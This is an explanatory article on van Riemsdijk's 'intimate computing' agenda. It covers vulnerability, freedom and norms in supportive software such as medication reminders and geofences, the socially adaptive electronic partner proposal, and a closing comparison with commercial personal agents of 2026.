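# Birna van Riemsdijk's research agenda on intimate computing

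## What intimate computing is and how the agenda arose

Intimate computing is the name that M. Birna van Riemsdijk, a computer scientist at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, gives to her research on software for technology that is closely involved in people's lives. She wants such software to take account of human vulnerability, meaning the openness to harm, dependence and change that is part of every human life. The research is part of artificial intelligence and draws heavily on philosophy and social science. The programs do modest things, such as reminding a patient to take her medicine or showing a parent where a child is. Van Riemsdijk is interested in who decides how such a program behaves, and in whether the people it helps keep some control over their own lives.

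### Intimate technology

Digital technology is intimate when it comes close to a person's body, behaviour, data or relationships, even if the device is outside the body or the data are not secret. Most intimate technology is ordinary. *Designing Good Intimate Technologies* (2018), Delft Design for Values' notice of a lecture by van Riemsdijk, lists self-tracking (the "quantified self"), apps that share a person's location, social media, high-tech clothing and smart homes that support their occupants' behaviour.

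Van Riemsdijk's short essay *Engineers, see that we can share the right data* discusses two newspaper stories: Germany's ban on children's smartwatches over surveillance concerns, and the approval of the first digital pill, which registers when a patient swallows it. Both events date from November 2017, so the undated essay was probably written soon afterwards. The pill can remind patients to take their medicine, but it also sends the doctor the date and time of each dose. A patient who dislikes this can only withdraw consent altogether, and the doctor then receives nothing. Van Riemsdijk worries about privacy, but also that people may feel less responsible for themselves when somebody is always monitoring them and ready to step in. Better data security would not prevent this, because it can happen even when only trusted people are watching.

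Van Riemsdijk did not invent the term, which was already current in Dutch public debate through the Rathenau Instituut. The institute studies the social effects of science and technology and tries to get citizens and politicians to discuss them. Its January 2014 essay *Intimate technology* (van Est, Rerimassie and colleagues, 2014) described an "intimate-technological revolution" and sorted the revolution's products by where they are in relation to a person.

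Technology *in us*, such as brain implants and artificial balance organs, becomes part of the body. Technology *between us* carries contact between people. The essay's examples include social media and an incubator mattress that warms and folds around a restless baby when a parent elsewhere lays a hand on a paired device. Technology *about us* collects knowledge about people, as do cameras that read a heart rate from the skin, supermarket records of what customers buy, and the electronic files that Dutch authorities keep on children. Technology *just like us* imitates people. The examples from 2014 were chatbots, lifelike computer games, and apps that cheer on a runner or a dieter.

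The categories overlap. The digital pill falls under three of them, since it works inside the patient, gathers data about her and changes how she and her doctor interact. This overlap helps in understanding van Riemsdijk's work, because her examples nearly always involve a relationship as well as a device.

Van Est and colleagues attributed the trend to the convergence of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, which together made devices smaller, smarter and more personal. They also reported an objection from Jan Vorstenbosch, who contributed to the blog on which the essay drew. He considered "intimate technology" a contradiction in terms, because intimacy is a human sense of confidentiality and connection, while technology consists of lifeless devices. They replied that the boundary between the two is shifting. This does not really answer him, because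 a device can intrude on intimacy without being capable of it. But the objection matters little for van Riemsdijk's purposes, because her sense of the term requires only that the technology comes close to a person and leaves open whether anyone can be intimate with a machine.

One interview in the essay bears on her later theme. An eighteen-year-old woman, deaf since infancy, had received a cochlear implant at age two, which lets her hear speech and other sounds to a limited extent. She was happy with it and said that she remained a deaf person. She socialized largely in the deaf world, sign language was her first language, and she objected to hearing parents who assume that a child with an implant no longer needs either. Her case is a clear example of a device that helps with a condition without eliminating it, and of the harm other people can do by assuming the condition is gone, though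 a single interview is weak evidence about implants.

The institute wanted a political response. Its director, Jan Staman, wrote in his preface to the essay that politicians had barely begun to deal with intimate technology, apart from privacy, and he judged the use of information technology to influence behaviour to be the most sensitive issue. Rathenau Instituut's *Strijd om onze intimiteit* ("battle for our intimacy"), a 2018 policy brief, urged coordination across government departments and a state commission on fundamental rights, modelled on the one that advised on the internet in 1999. Van Riemsdijk's essay, which appeared in the institute's series *Decent Digitisation*, addressed engineers rather than legislators and officials, and asked how they should write the software, given that such technology exists.

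### Computing with vulnerability

On her University of Twente profile, van Riemsdijk describes her mission as developing theory and software for intimate technologies that take human vulnerability into account when they support people in daily life. In 2018 she put forward a shorter formulation, "intimate computing is computing with vulnerability". Her aim was technology that helps people engage with and reflect on their vulnerabilities in daily life, including those that technology has helped to shape.

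Computing *with* vulnerability requires the designer to start from a user who forgets things, falls ill, relies on others and can be harmed, by the software or otherwise. This is narrower than computing *about* intimate matters, which would include any program that handles heart rates, whereabouts or medical records, even if the company behind it treated its users purely as a source of data.

With the digital pill, a designer who thinks only about the data will see missed doses and report them. On van Riemsdijk's approach, the patient is exposed to illness if she forgets a dose and to constant monitoring by other people if the software reports everything. How much each risk matters depends on the patient. Van Riemsdijk argues that someone who forgets occasionally needs only a direct alert and has no reason to share all her data with her doctor or family, whereas someone who forgets constantly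 does need to share it because others cannot help her otherwise.

Philosophers have more exact terms for this. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a paper on AI systems that behave in humanlike ways, treats vulnerability as a condition of being a person, which everyone shares but not equally. Its categories fit the pill well. *Inherent* vulnerability comes with being human, as susceptibility to illness does. *Situational* vulnerability comes from circumstances, such as living in isolation. *Pathogenic* vulnerability comes from measures people take against harm, such as a monitoring system that leaves a patient less able to look after herself. An engineer is most likely to miss this kind of failure, since the system may be working exactly as the engineer specified.

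Some work on vulnerability and computers has a different starting point. Van Riemsdijk's research group at Twente, Human-Media Interaction, hosted a symposium in December 2021 whose organisers wanted to construct a scale of vulnerability. According to the University of Twente's *4TU H&T Symposium on Vulnerability and Human Computer Interaction*, studies often find that a technology works for a large majority of its target group, and the organisers wanted to know why it fails the rest and how to measure a person's level of vulnerability. The question is fair, because knowing that all people are vulnerable doesn't tell a designer whom to help first, and van Riemsdijk's own pill example depends on telling one patient from another. But a scale risks treating only the people at one end as vulnerable, so that everyone else gets software designed for someone who never needs help.

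Van Riemsdijk has since worked on the concept of vulnerability with philosophers. *Three Perspectives on Human Vulnerability* (van Grunsven, Jacobs and colleagues, 2025), a journal article she wrote with eight others, sets out individualist, relationalist and enactivist views of vulnerability. It urges engineers to use all three, partly because technology meant to reduce a vulnerability can worsen it or create a new one.

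### Agents, norms and values

Van Riemsdijk's technical work rests on three terms that have slightly stricter meanings in her field than in ordinary use. An *agent* is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses its next action in pursuit of a goal, without a command for every step. A supportive agent does this to help someone in daily life, by reminding or advising them, alerting others, or acting on their behalf.

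A *norm* is an explicit statement of what someone expects a person or a system to do, or not to do, in a given situation. A *value* is something a person considers important, such as safety, privacy or freedom, and is the reason for the norm.

Van Riemsdijk brings these together in a household example. A patient and her family agree that she will take her medication every day at 6 p.m. and that the software, which is the agent, will alert the family if she does not. The first part of the agreement is a norm for the patient, and the second is a norm for the software. Both norms serve the value of her health. Her privacy is also a value, which is why the software tells the family about a missed dose but not about everything else she does that day.

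Suppose it is 6.01 p.m. and the patient has not taken her medicine. The software could alert her family at once or wait another thirty minutes. Van Riemsdijk says the right choice depends on the situation, and the wording of the agreement does not settle it. The values behind the agreement can help. If the drug works only when taken punctually, safety is a reason to send the alert immediately. If half an hour makes no medical difference, she may simply be on the telephone, and an alert at 6.01 would intrude on her without benefiting anyone.

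This is why the norms have to be explicit. If a programmer wrote "alert at 6.00" into the code, the software would run, but the patient could not change the rule and the program would have no information about its purpose. If the program instead stores the agreement as a norm linked to the values it serves, the family can revise it when circumstances change, and the software can reason from those values when the wording does not cover a situation.

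All this requires a lot of exchange between user and machine, since the user has to tell the program what she expects and the program has to check what she meant. On her University of Twente profile, van Riemsdijk calls the models and techniques that would let a person and a machine build and interpret knowledge together in this way Interactive Machine Reasoning. The purpose is what she calls Responsible Agency, meaning that people keep their agency in shaping their lives with technology. In the essay for the Rathenau Instituut, she stated these abilities as requirements and did not describe a program that already had them.

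### From agent programming to intimate computing

Van Riemsdijk came to these questions from a technical background. She received her doctorate from Utrecht University in 2006 for research on cognitive agent programming, in which a programmer describes an agent by its beliefs, goals and similar attributes. She specialised in the semantics of these programming languages, meaning exact definitions of what a program does when it runs. This relates to her later work because a norm also needs an exact meaning before a machine can reason with it.

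After two years as a postdoctoral researcher at LMU Munich, she became assistant professor at Delft University of Technology in 2008. There, she says, her research gradually turned towards agents that support people in daily life and take their norms and values into account. This work won her the Dutch Prize for Research in ICT in 2014 and a Vidi, a personal research grant. The Vidi project was called CoreSAEP, with SAEP standing for "socially adaptive electronic partner". In 2015, van Riemsdijk, Catholijn Jonker and Victor Lesser presented the idea of such a partner, a supportive agent whose norms people can change while it runs, at a leading conference on software agents. At the same conference, she and three other colleagues presented a formal framework for agents that comply with norms.

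Neither paper has intimacy or vulnerability in its title. Those words became prominent in her work around 2018. While still at Delft, Van Riemsdijk signed the essay on the digital pill as Assistant Professor of Intimate Computing, and in June 2018 she gave one of the university's public Van Leeuwenhoek lectures, on designing good intimate technologies. TU Delft's *Van Leeuwenhoek lecture on Intimate Technology* (2018), which accompanied the recording, mentions gains in health, efficiency, safety and connection with other people, but also raises a concern about what such technologies do to us as humans, especially when they use artificial intelligence and data science. The phrase "computing with vulnerability" dates from the same year. In 2019 she moved to Twente as associate professor of Intimate Computing.

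Van Riemsdijk began her project on norms and values before she described it in terms of vulnerability. The two fit together well enough, since a person who can renegotiate what her software reports is better placed to deal with her dependence on others. But because the vulnerability framing came later, an experiment designed to find out whether an app serves users' values does not necessarily test computing with vulnerability.

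No book sets out the whole agenda. TU Delft's repository has 40 records under van Riemsdijk's name, mostly technical and empirical papers with various co-authors, and she keeps a website with her publications. The five papers she highlights on her Twente profile date from 2015 to 2019 and deal with electronic partners, compliance with norms, behaviour change, conflicts between norms, and children's values in a location-sharing app. The philosophy is found in the short essay, the lecture, the 2018 formula and the 2025 article, which was written by nine people and so does not state her position alone.

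## Vulnerability, freedom and relationships as design concepts

Engineers can do little with the phrase "computing with vulnerability" without an explanation of what vulnerability is. Van Riemsdijk's design goals also depend on a particular idea of freedom, which she took from the philosophy of technology and applied to the digital pill. She and eight co-authors later analyzed vulnerability more closely in the 2025 article.

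### Three perspectives on vulnerability

Van Grunsven and colleagues wrote for engineers in responsible computing, focusing mainly on assistive technology. They argue that vulnerability has several dimensions and that each perspective on it brings out a different one. They draw on philosophy and critical disability studies, which examines how societies come to treat some bodies and minds as normal and others as defective.

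The names of the three perspectives correspond to familiar positions in philosophy. On an *individualist* view, a person is vulnerable because of something about her own body or mind, such as a poor memory or a weak heart. Medicine mostly takes this view, and disability scholars speak of a "medical model" that places disability in the individual. On a *relationalist* view, vulnerability arises between people. A patient who relies on her daughter to fetch her medicine can be harmed if the daughter is careless or overbearing, and a description of the patient alone would not reveal this. Feminist philosophers did much to develop this view, opposing a picture of the self as independent and needing others only in exceptional cases.

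*Enactivism*, a theory of mind, holds that thinking is something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings, not something that happens only inside the head. People perceive their surroundings partly as possibilities for action, or "affordances". A staircase is a way up for one person and a barrier for someone in a wheelchair. On this view, people are vulnerable because they are living bodies that have to keep finding their way in an environment that may suit them well or badly.

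Van Grunsven, the article's lead author, applies this idea to disability at more length in *Disabled Body‐Minds in Hostile Environments* (2025). She criticises a "quasi-Cartesian" picture of how bodies and minds should function and of what technology should do for them. She argues that this picture makes Western technology ableist, meaning that it favours people who match a presumed norm and leaves others with fewer possibilities for action. She suggests, more tentatively, that it also threatens human and planetary flourishing at large. The advice to engineers doesn't depend on this much bigger claim.

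The enactivist view also has roots in phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience as people live it. In *Three Embodied Dimensions of Communication*, van Grunsven, van Balen and Bollen (2024) start from the phenomenologists' view that human beings are always intertwined with a world that other people and tools help shape. The perspectives are not entirely distinct, however. Some defenders of neurodiversity object that enactivist accounts of disability still begin from the individual, and so have more in common with the first perspective than enactivists would like.

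Communication aids for people who have difficulty with speech, such as a tablet that speaks the words a user selects, show how much the choice of perspective can matter. *AAC Technology, Autism, and the Empathic Turn* (Van Grunsven and Roeser, 2021) examines how these aids affect autistic users. An aid can help other people empathise with the user, but it can also pressure an autistic person to communicate in non-autistic ways. In that case, only the other person in the conversation can express themselves authentically.

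A designer with an individualist perspective would see a person who cannot reliably speak, and would measure success by how many words the device lets her produce. A designer who ignored this benefit would fail her, but the device could provide it and still make her sound like someone else. A relationalist designer would ask whether the other person in the conversation is also adapting, for example by waiting longer for an answer. An enactivist designer would notice that the user already expresses herself by moving, gesturing or turning away, and that a screen between them may lead the other person to stop watching for this.

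A designer who uses only one of these perspectives will also overlook something. An individualist may create a new vulnerability by teaching everyone to treat the device's output as all the user has to say. A relationalist could focus so much on the listener's attitude that they miss the user's fatigue or pain. An enactivist who concentrates on the fit between body and surroundings might never ask who else can read the stored conversations.

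Van Grunsven and colleagues say that, in this sense, the three perspectives together can lower the risk of making things worse. Their argument about what designers overlook is reasonable, but it does not establish that teams who use all three build better devices. They call for more work on how to bring the perspectives into participatory design, where future users take part, and on how to divide responsibility within a team so that someone adopts each perspective.

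### Whether the concept is too vague

Vulnerability is open to the complaint that it can mean anything, because it has three perspectives and no single definition. Tang, Lima and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond "Vulnerable Populations"*, trace this complaint through research ethics and law. The main American regulation on research with human subjects protects vulnerable people without defining vulnerability, and it gives ethics boards little guidance on how to address it. Institutions often fall back on lists of vulnerable groups, such as children, which critics consider static and too simple.

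The most useful reply comes from Pierce and colleagues, cybersecurity researchers whom Tang and colleagues cite. They propose that researchers ask "Who is vulnerable to what?" and who applies the label. For the digital pill, these questions distinguish the patient's vulnerability to illness from her vulnerability to monitoring. Her doctor may call her vulnerable because of her illness and never consider the monitoring.

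Tang and colleagues also report a distinction made by Carl Coleman, a scholar of research ethics. Some people are vulnerable because they have difficulty giving proper consent, others because they face a greater risk of harm. A patient with dementia and a clear-headed patient with a dangerous heart condition might both be listed as vulnerable users, but they need different software. The first may need someone to help her decide what to share, while the second mainly needs a prompt alert.

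The word "vulnerability" is too vague on its own, but a designer can solve this by always naming the harm and the person exposed to it. Everyone is vulnerable, but knowing this doesn't help with a design until someone has specified who is vulnerable and to what.

### Freedom instead of autonomy

In her essay for the Rathenau Instituut, van Riemsdijk recommends that engineers work with philosophers and apply the theory of technological mediation. She argues that technology influences what people do, so their actions with it are never entirely autonomous and it would be a mistake to aim for complete autonomy. In her view, people can still exercise freedom by being conscious of how they use technology, and personal and intimate technology should support them in this.

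The essay names no philosopher, but its argument closely follows the work of Peter-Paul Verbeek, who developed mediation theory at the University of Twente. In *What Things Do*, Verbeek built on the philosophers Don Ihde, Bruno Latour and Albert Borgmann to describe how technologies mediate people's actions and perceptions of the world. He opposed an older philosophy of technology, associated with Karl Jaspers and Martin Heidegger, in which technology as a whole threatened to alienate people from themselves, and he preferred to look at particular devices. In *Materializing Morality* (2006) he took up the idea of a "script", meaning the way an artefact prescribes what its users do, as a speed bump makes drivers slow down. Scholars had mostly used the idea to describe technology, and Verbeek brought it into the ethics of design.

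Verbeek (2009) gives the full account of freedom in a later article, *Ambient Intelligence and Persuasive Technology*, which covers smart environments and devices designed to change behaviour. He argues that technologies give direction to what people do and experience, although they lack consciousness and so do not have intentions as people do. When a fuel gauge prompts a driver to change gear early, he can think about the suggestion and ignore it, but without the gauge he would not have faced that choice. Verbeek concludes that people have no sovereignty over technology, so nobody who used it would be free if freedom meant the absence of outside influence.

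Verbeek therefore draws on Michel Foucault and defines freedom instead as a person's capability to develop a relation to the influences on her. To do this, she has to understand how a particular device influences her, not just that technology affects people in general. Verbeek distinguishes three kinds of influence. A speed limiter *coerces* by preventing a driver from going faster. A phone service that counts the calories in photographs of meals *persuades* by giving feedback. Other technologies *seduce* by making one option more attractive than another. Once people see which of these is happening, they can get some distance from it and experiment with how they use the device.

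Verbeek's main example is a trial in the Dutch city of Tilburg with cars that automatically kept to the local speed limit. Most drivers came to like the system, because they developed a calmer driving style that they enjoyed. Verbeek interprets this as giving up some supposed autonomy and gaining a form of freedom in return.

That reading is open to doubt, because people often come to like what they cannot change. The drivers' satisfaction shows that a restriction can be pleasant to live with, but it is weak evidence that they were free. To tell whether they had developed a relation to the limiter in Verbeek's sense, it would help to know whether they could have switched it off, and whether they would have kept it on.

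The contrast between freedom and autonomy also depends on what autonomy means. Verbeek takes it to mean the absence of factors that try to control or influence a person. Many philosophers use a less demanding definition. Gerald Dworkin, for instance, understood autonomy as the capacity to reflect on one's desires and to accept or change them, which is very close to what Verbeek calls freedom. The disagreement is therefore partly about words. Van Riemsdijk ends her essay by saying the point is "to make our own, individual choices", which most readers would call autonomy. Her argument holds whichever word is used, because an engineer who cannot remove a device's influence can still make it visible.

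To be free, users must be able to influence what a technology does as well as see it. The patient with the digital pill may know exactly what it sends to her doctor but have no way to change this except by withdrawing her consent. Being conscious of how she uses the technology then makes her hardly freer. The argument about freedom therefore needs the practical proposal in van Riemsdijk's essay, software with which users can agree on what to share. Verbeek similarly expects people to help shape technology's effect on their lives as well as notice it.

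### The pill at 6.01 p.m.

The family's agreement leaves open whether the software should send its alert at 6.01 or wait half an hour, and van Riemsdijk's answer is that it depends on the situation. A simple calculation shows what it depends on. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has really forgotten, *H* the harm that further delay would do if she has, and *B* the burden on her of an alert that nobody needed. Alerting the family is the better choice when

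*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*.

Suppose that at 6.01 there is only a one in ten chance that she has forgotten, since she may be on the telephone or the sensor may have missed the pill. A message to the family is justified only if the harm of waiting is more than nine times the burden of a needless alert. If the chance has risen to one half by 6.30, the harm only has to be greater than the burden. For a patient who constantly forgets, *p* is already high at 6.01, so the same agreement can justify an immediate alert for her and a delay for someone else. The numbers are invented, but the calculation explains why van Riemsdijk wants software that adapts to the person.

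A third option is the direct alert that van Riemsdijk recommends for patients who forget only occasionally. A reminder at 6.01 is only a small inconvenience to the patient, and her response shows whether she had forgotten. The software needs to contact the family only if she doesn't react. This leaves the decision to her for as long as she is able to make it, and fits van Riemsdijk's idea of freedom better than either of the two answers van Riemsdijk mentions at 6.01.

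The calculation leaves open who chooses the values of *H* and *B*. A worried son would probably put the harm of a missed dose very high and his mother's irritation near zero, and she might do the reverse. A manufacturer that fixes the waiting time at the factory makes that choice for both of them without telling them. Verbeek holds that designers are responsible for trying to foresee a device's effects, including unintended ones, and for making explicit the standards they build into it.

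### Responsible agency and the risk of paternalism

On her University of Twente profile, van Riemsdijk connects her larger goal of responsible agency with responsible AI, a field mostly concerned with the duties of those who build or deploy a system. Responsible agency also covers the person who lives with the system.

Verbeek's work helps explain why agency and responsibility belong together here. He separates causal responsibility, being the cause of something, from moral responsibility, which people usually assign only to someone who acted freely and consciously. A device that steers behaviour complicates both conditions. If the patient misses a dose because she has come to rely on a reminder that failed, she is part of the cause, but it would be harsh to blame only her. Verbeek's solution is to let users and designers each take responsibility for their share in what happens.

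This creates a risk that neither author fully addresses. A company could offer a patient dozens of settings and then hold her responsible for every bad result because she chose the settings, which would leave her less protected even though she nominally had more agency. Responsible agency is meaningful in such a case only if she can understand the settings and revise them after something goes wrong.

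The opposite danger is paternalism, since a designer who has classed someone as vulnerable may be tempted to decide for her. Social policy researchers have found that measures for "vulnerable" groups often combine care with control, and that authorities can overlook the dangers of their own interventions. Van Riemsdijk's pill example raises the same worry, because she says that patients who constantly forget need to share their data to get help, but does not say who decides which patients belong in this group.

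The usual categories of bioethics are of limited help here. *Two ethical concerns about the use of persuasive technology for vulnerable people* explains that the dominant scheme distinguishes rational persuasion, which works through reasons, from coercion, which removes choice, and counts everything in between as manipulation. A beep at six o'clock offers no reasons and removes no choice, so the scheme would class it with deliberate trickery. The article therefore proposes new definitions of all three categories.

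Van Riemsdijk answers the charge of paternalism by saying that users should decide how to share their data. Verbeek would add that leaving people entirely alone is impossible, since every design influences them somehow, and that refusing to deal with that influence responsibly is immoral. These replies work well for a competent adult who sometimes forgets her medicine. They work less well for a person with advanced dementia, who may be unable to consider how a device affects her, as freedom through awareness requires, or to revise an agreement. Somebody else will have to make some decisions for her, and the best the software can do is follow wishes she expressed earlier and leave her the choices she can still make.

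### Relationships and the flow of information

The agreement about the pill involves a family and a doctor, so privacy must mean more than the patient keeping her data to herself. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of *contextual integrity*, developed in the 2000s, suits such cases. Under this theory, information flows properly when it follows the norms of the social setting where people share it. A patient expects to tell her doctor about her symptoms, but would rightly object if the doctor told her employer.

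Nissenbaum describes an information flow by whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. In the family's agreement, the software alerts the patient's relatives when she misses a dose and at no other time. The commercial pill in van Riemsdijk's essay sends the doctor the date and time of every dose for as long as the patient consents. The two arrangements use the same medicine and sensor but differ in recipient, kind of information and terms. A privacy setting with only "on" and "off" cannot express any of these differences.

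Van Riemsdijk's essay does not mention Nissenbaum, who begins with the norms that a setting already has and treats a departure from them as a reason for suspicion. Van Riemsdijk wants the people involved to write their own norms. This helps at home, where a daughter may be both a relative and a carer and the customary norms for those roles conflict. But a patient who depends on her daughter may agree to be monitored because she is afraid to refuse, and the software would carry out that agreement. Established norms, such as medical confidentiality, offer some protection because the weaker party does not have to negotiate them.

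Tang and colleagues propose studying vulnerability as a system of layers, including family, community and the wider culture, which affect one another and change over time. They criticise research that picks out a population as vulnerable and then studies its members' experiences. They argue that such research misses differences within the group, fails to capture the social conditions that produce vulnerability, and can make the group seem alien to everyone else. They developed their layered approach mainly from research on security and privacy, with older adults as their case study, and they acknowledge that most of the work they cite comes from rich Western countries.

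Their criticism of labels mostly does not apply to van Riemsdijk, since she starts from what a particular person can and cannot do. Their point about layers is harder to answer, because an agreement between a patient and her family cannot change the terms of her health insurance. If an insurer offered lower premiums to patients who share every dose, many would accept, and "it should be up to users" would mean little to someone who needed the discount. Tang and colleagues also report that some researchers resist calling everyone vulnerable because doing so can hide the barriers that only some people face.

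Van Grunsven's work on hostile environments is the best reply from within the agenda, since she attributes much of the harm to how societies build their surroundings and to the assumptions behind their technology. Van Riemsdijk's essay also addresses one of the outer layers directly, because she wrote it for engineers. A patient cannot agree to share only her missed doses unless engineers have built a pill that allows it, but legislators would have to bar insurers from penalising patients who use that option.

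## How it differs from ordinary personal-assistant design

A pill that reports only missed doses would still need software that lets a patient and her family decide what is worth reporting. Van Riemsdijk had proposed such software before she wrote about the pill. *Creating Socially Adaptive Electronic Partners* (van Riemsdijk, Jonker and Lesser, 2015) describes an electronic partner (SAEP) that belongs to one person but takes account of what other people expect of it. The paper sets out a problem and the research needed to solve it, but does not present a working program.

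### The virtual fence

The paper has two premises. The first is that supportive technology is social, because the help it gives someone is subject to the norms of the people around that person, such as relatives and carers. The second is that existing products hardwire those norms, so the people concerned cannot change them.

Van Riemsdijk and her co-authors illustrate both premises with geofencing, which uses GPS to draw a virtual fence around an area that a child or a person with dementia should not leave. Call the child P0, the parent who set up the system P1, and the area A. The product then contains two norms:

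N1: P1 expects P0 to stay inside A.

N2: If P0 goes outside A, the system must notify P1 at once.

N1 applies to the child and N2 to the software. The software cannot stop the child from breaking N1, so it can only report a breach.

A second parent, P2, might be preparing a birthday surprise for P1 and not want the system to show P1 where the child is. The system cannot store a norm from P2, so it sends the alert and spoils the surprise. On another day, P2 might come home early and take the child along to buy groceries. No one has asked for secrecy this time, but the child has left A, so the system follows N2 and sends an alert that does nothing for the child's safety and needlessly frightens P1.

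A third rule that blocks the alert whenever P2 is with the child would deal with both cases, but van Riemsdijk and colleagues say such repairs miss the underlying problem, which is that the right norms keep changing. People join and leave a family's circle, a person with dementia loses abilities, and whether a place is safe can depend on the neighbourhood, the activity and who else is there. They cite the roboticist Gal Kaminka, who argued that rules chosen at design time take a great deal of programming and leave a machine unable to cope with the unexpected.

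Suppose the parents separate and a court restricts P2's contact with the child. The third rule would then silence the alarm when P1 needs it most. A developer could add a fourth rule for court orders, but ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, and nobody will have thought about most of them.

In a household where little changes, two or three good fixed rules may be enough, and they are easier to understand than a program that reasons. A SAEP would not find out about the court order by itself, but it would let P1 withdraw the exception the same evening without waiting for the manufacturer.

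### One owner, several people with a say

Researchers had already built personal assistants that were much less rigid than a geofence. They had studied when an assistant should act alone and when it should ask, how it could persuade its user to do something, and how it could model the user's preferences. But most of this work concerned one assistant and one user. A SAEP also has one owner, the person whose daily life it supports, but other people with the appropriate rights can add or change norms. In the geofencing example, the owner would presumably be the child, although both norms come from a parent.

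These people can change the norms while the software is running. Van Riemsdijk and her co-authors also want a SAEP to suggest norms after observing how people behave. They would let it learn norms that make it more convenient to use, but they think people might have to state any norm that affects safety explicitly.

An ordinary product follows its rules whatever happens, whereas a SAEP may break a norm for the sake of a more important value. After an accident, for instance, it could release its owner's medical data to someone who can help but has no medical certificate. On the shopping trip, it would detect that the child is outside A, look up safety as the value behind N2, and check whether the child is in danger. Since a trusted adult is there, it could decide not to give a warning.

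Each of these steps can go wrong. P2's telephone may be in the child's bag while P2 is somewhere else, or P1 may have stopped trusting P2. As with the missed pill, the right choice depends on how bad each mistake would be. If missing a real emergency is a thousand times worse than sending a needless alert, the software should withhold the alert only when the chance of an emergency is below about one in a thousand. On the shopping trip, a gentler message telling P1 that the child is out with P2 would often be better. But that message would ruin the birthday surprise, so in that case the software would still have to decide whose norm takes priority, even if it had established that the child was safe.

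The last difference is that the software should disclose when it cannot do what is asked of it. Earlier work on agents and norms mostly assumed a self-interested agent that complies when the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. In their formal work on norm compliance, van Riemsdijk and colleagues were more concerned with whether an agent is able to comply, and they wanted it to work this out before accepting a norm. If it cannot comply, it should tell the person who set the norm and ask for a solution. For example, a geofence with a patchy network connection cannot guarantee an immediate alert. A parent who doesn't know this may assume that no alert means nothing is wrong, when they could have telephoned the child.

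### What the proposal left open

The paper sorts the remaining difficulties into interaction, reasoning and ethics. The main interaction problem is finding a language for norms that is rich enough for family life and simple enough for the family to use. People would also need to see when the software has broken a norm, or is about to, and why. Making the software more intelligent does not automatically make it easier to follow. The developers of Electric Elves, an earlier set of office assistants, found that users could be disconcerted when an assistant behaved differently from one day to the next, even if it had learned to do its job better.

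The software must reason fast enough for ordinary use, and it must look ahead. If it detects that a child is walking towards the edge of the permitted area, it can still remind the child, but after the breach it can only report it. It must also learn from very few examples, because no family has thousands of emergencies for it to learn from. The paper therefore expresses doubt that methods needing many trials, such as reinforcement learning, are suitable.

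Van Riemsdijk and colleagues thought software that can follow the norms of each setting could ease some privacy concerns, and they cited Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity in support. But they acknowledged that letting people change those norms may also create more opportunities for abuse. Their birthday example shows how serious the abuse could be, because when one parent asks to hide a child's whereabouts from the other, the software has no way to distinguish a planned party from a planned abduction.

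They therefore wanted limits that users could not override, and gave the example of a school using the geofence to find out whether a child is skipping classes. They call this use unethical without giving an argument, and some parents would welcome it. The paper does not say who should decide where such limits lie, and its authors expected that the ethical challenges would probably never be solved completely.

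### Who may set norms for someone else

The proposal depends heavily on the phrase "appropriate rights", which is least clear for the people geofencing is meant to protect. Parents have a good claim to set norms for a young child, but that claim weakens as the child grows up, so a fence that is reasonable at six may be hard to justify at sixteen. Two parents can also disagree, and software that follows the most recent instruction would encourage each to keep overriding the other.

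OpenAI's parental controls for its chatbot, ChatGPT, are a partial answer for teenagers. According to OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, a parent can manage certain settings once the teenager has accepted an invitation to link their accounts, including whether the company may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. The teenager agrees to the link but not to each setting. This is a workable compromise, though a teenager can find it difficult to decline the invitation when the parent pays for their phone.

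Dementia reverses the direction of change, because an adult who used to decide everything gradually becomes less able to. A daughter who sets the fence around her father's neighbourhood and receives the alerts also has her own interest in where it goes, since a smaller area gives her more peace of mind but takes away his walks. It would be safer to divide the right to set the fence. She could propose one and receive the alerts, but a change that restricts him further would need his agreement while he can give it, and later the agreement of someone who does not benefit from the restriction. Norms could also expire unless people renew them, so that a fence drawn during a bad month does not last for years. The SAEP paper specifies none of this, but software that stores norms explicitly, along with who set them, could support it.

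### Personal agents on sale in late 2026

When the SAEP paper appeared, software that could run a person's errands across many services was mostly a research topic. Meta launched such an agent, Muse, on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI launched another, Dots, on September 29. The paper provides a standard for judging them, although the judgement that follows is not van Riemsdijk's.

Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots both adapt to the user far better than the products the paper criticised. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that proactively helps people meet their goals. It can order groceries or call customer service, according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that dots learn what matters to the user and find ways to help before being asked. In one example, a dot notices that a television the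 user bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that dots keep learning from feedback and can connect to more than 4,000 apps.

Users can also set norms while the agent is in service. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that the user gives a dot its goals and defines what it may do on its own. The company provides "Custom Rules" for the user's preferences and runs a separate check before a dot acts. Users can now express in ordinary sentences much of what the 2015 paper called for a special language of norms to express. Its authors also hoped that agents would learn from few examples, and this has largely happened, though in a way they did not foresee. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, and the model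 can then pick up one person's habits from a handful of corrections.

Other people have gained much less. In OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, one heading describes dots as "an extension of you" and another reads "You're always in control"; in both, "you" means the user. Yet these agents deal with other people all the time. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) recounts that a dot tested by the journalist Casey Newton turned down a radio programme's request because it clashed with his schedule. One of OpenAI's examples is a dot that helps rearrange volunteers' shifts at an event. The volunteers can presumably complain to the organiser, but the organiser's dot contains no norms of theirs.

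Suppose a woman pays for her husband's surprise birthday trip from a joint account that his dot can read. OpenAI advertises that a dot will catch an unexpected increase in an internet bill, so it could also point out her payment. She cannot tell it to keep quiet, because only he can set its rules. A good language model might infer from the date that the trip is a present and not mention it. A geofence could not do that, but she would still be relying on a guess, whereas a SAEP would give her a recognised way to make the request. The husband might reasonably refuse to own an agent that keeps secrets from him on his wife's instructions. Companies that serve only the user avoid this conflict, and many customers will prefer that.

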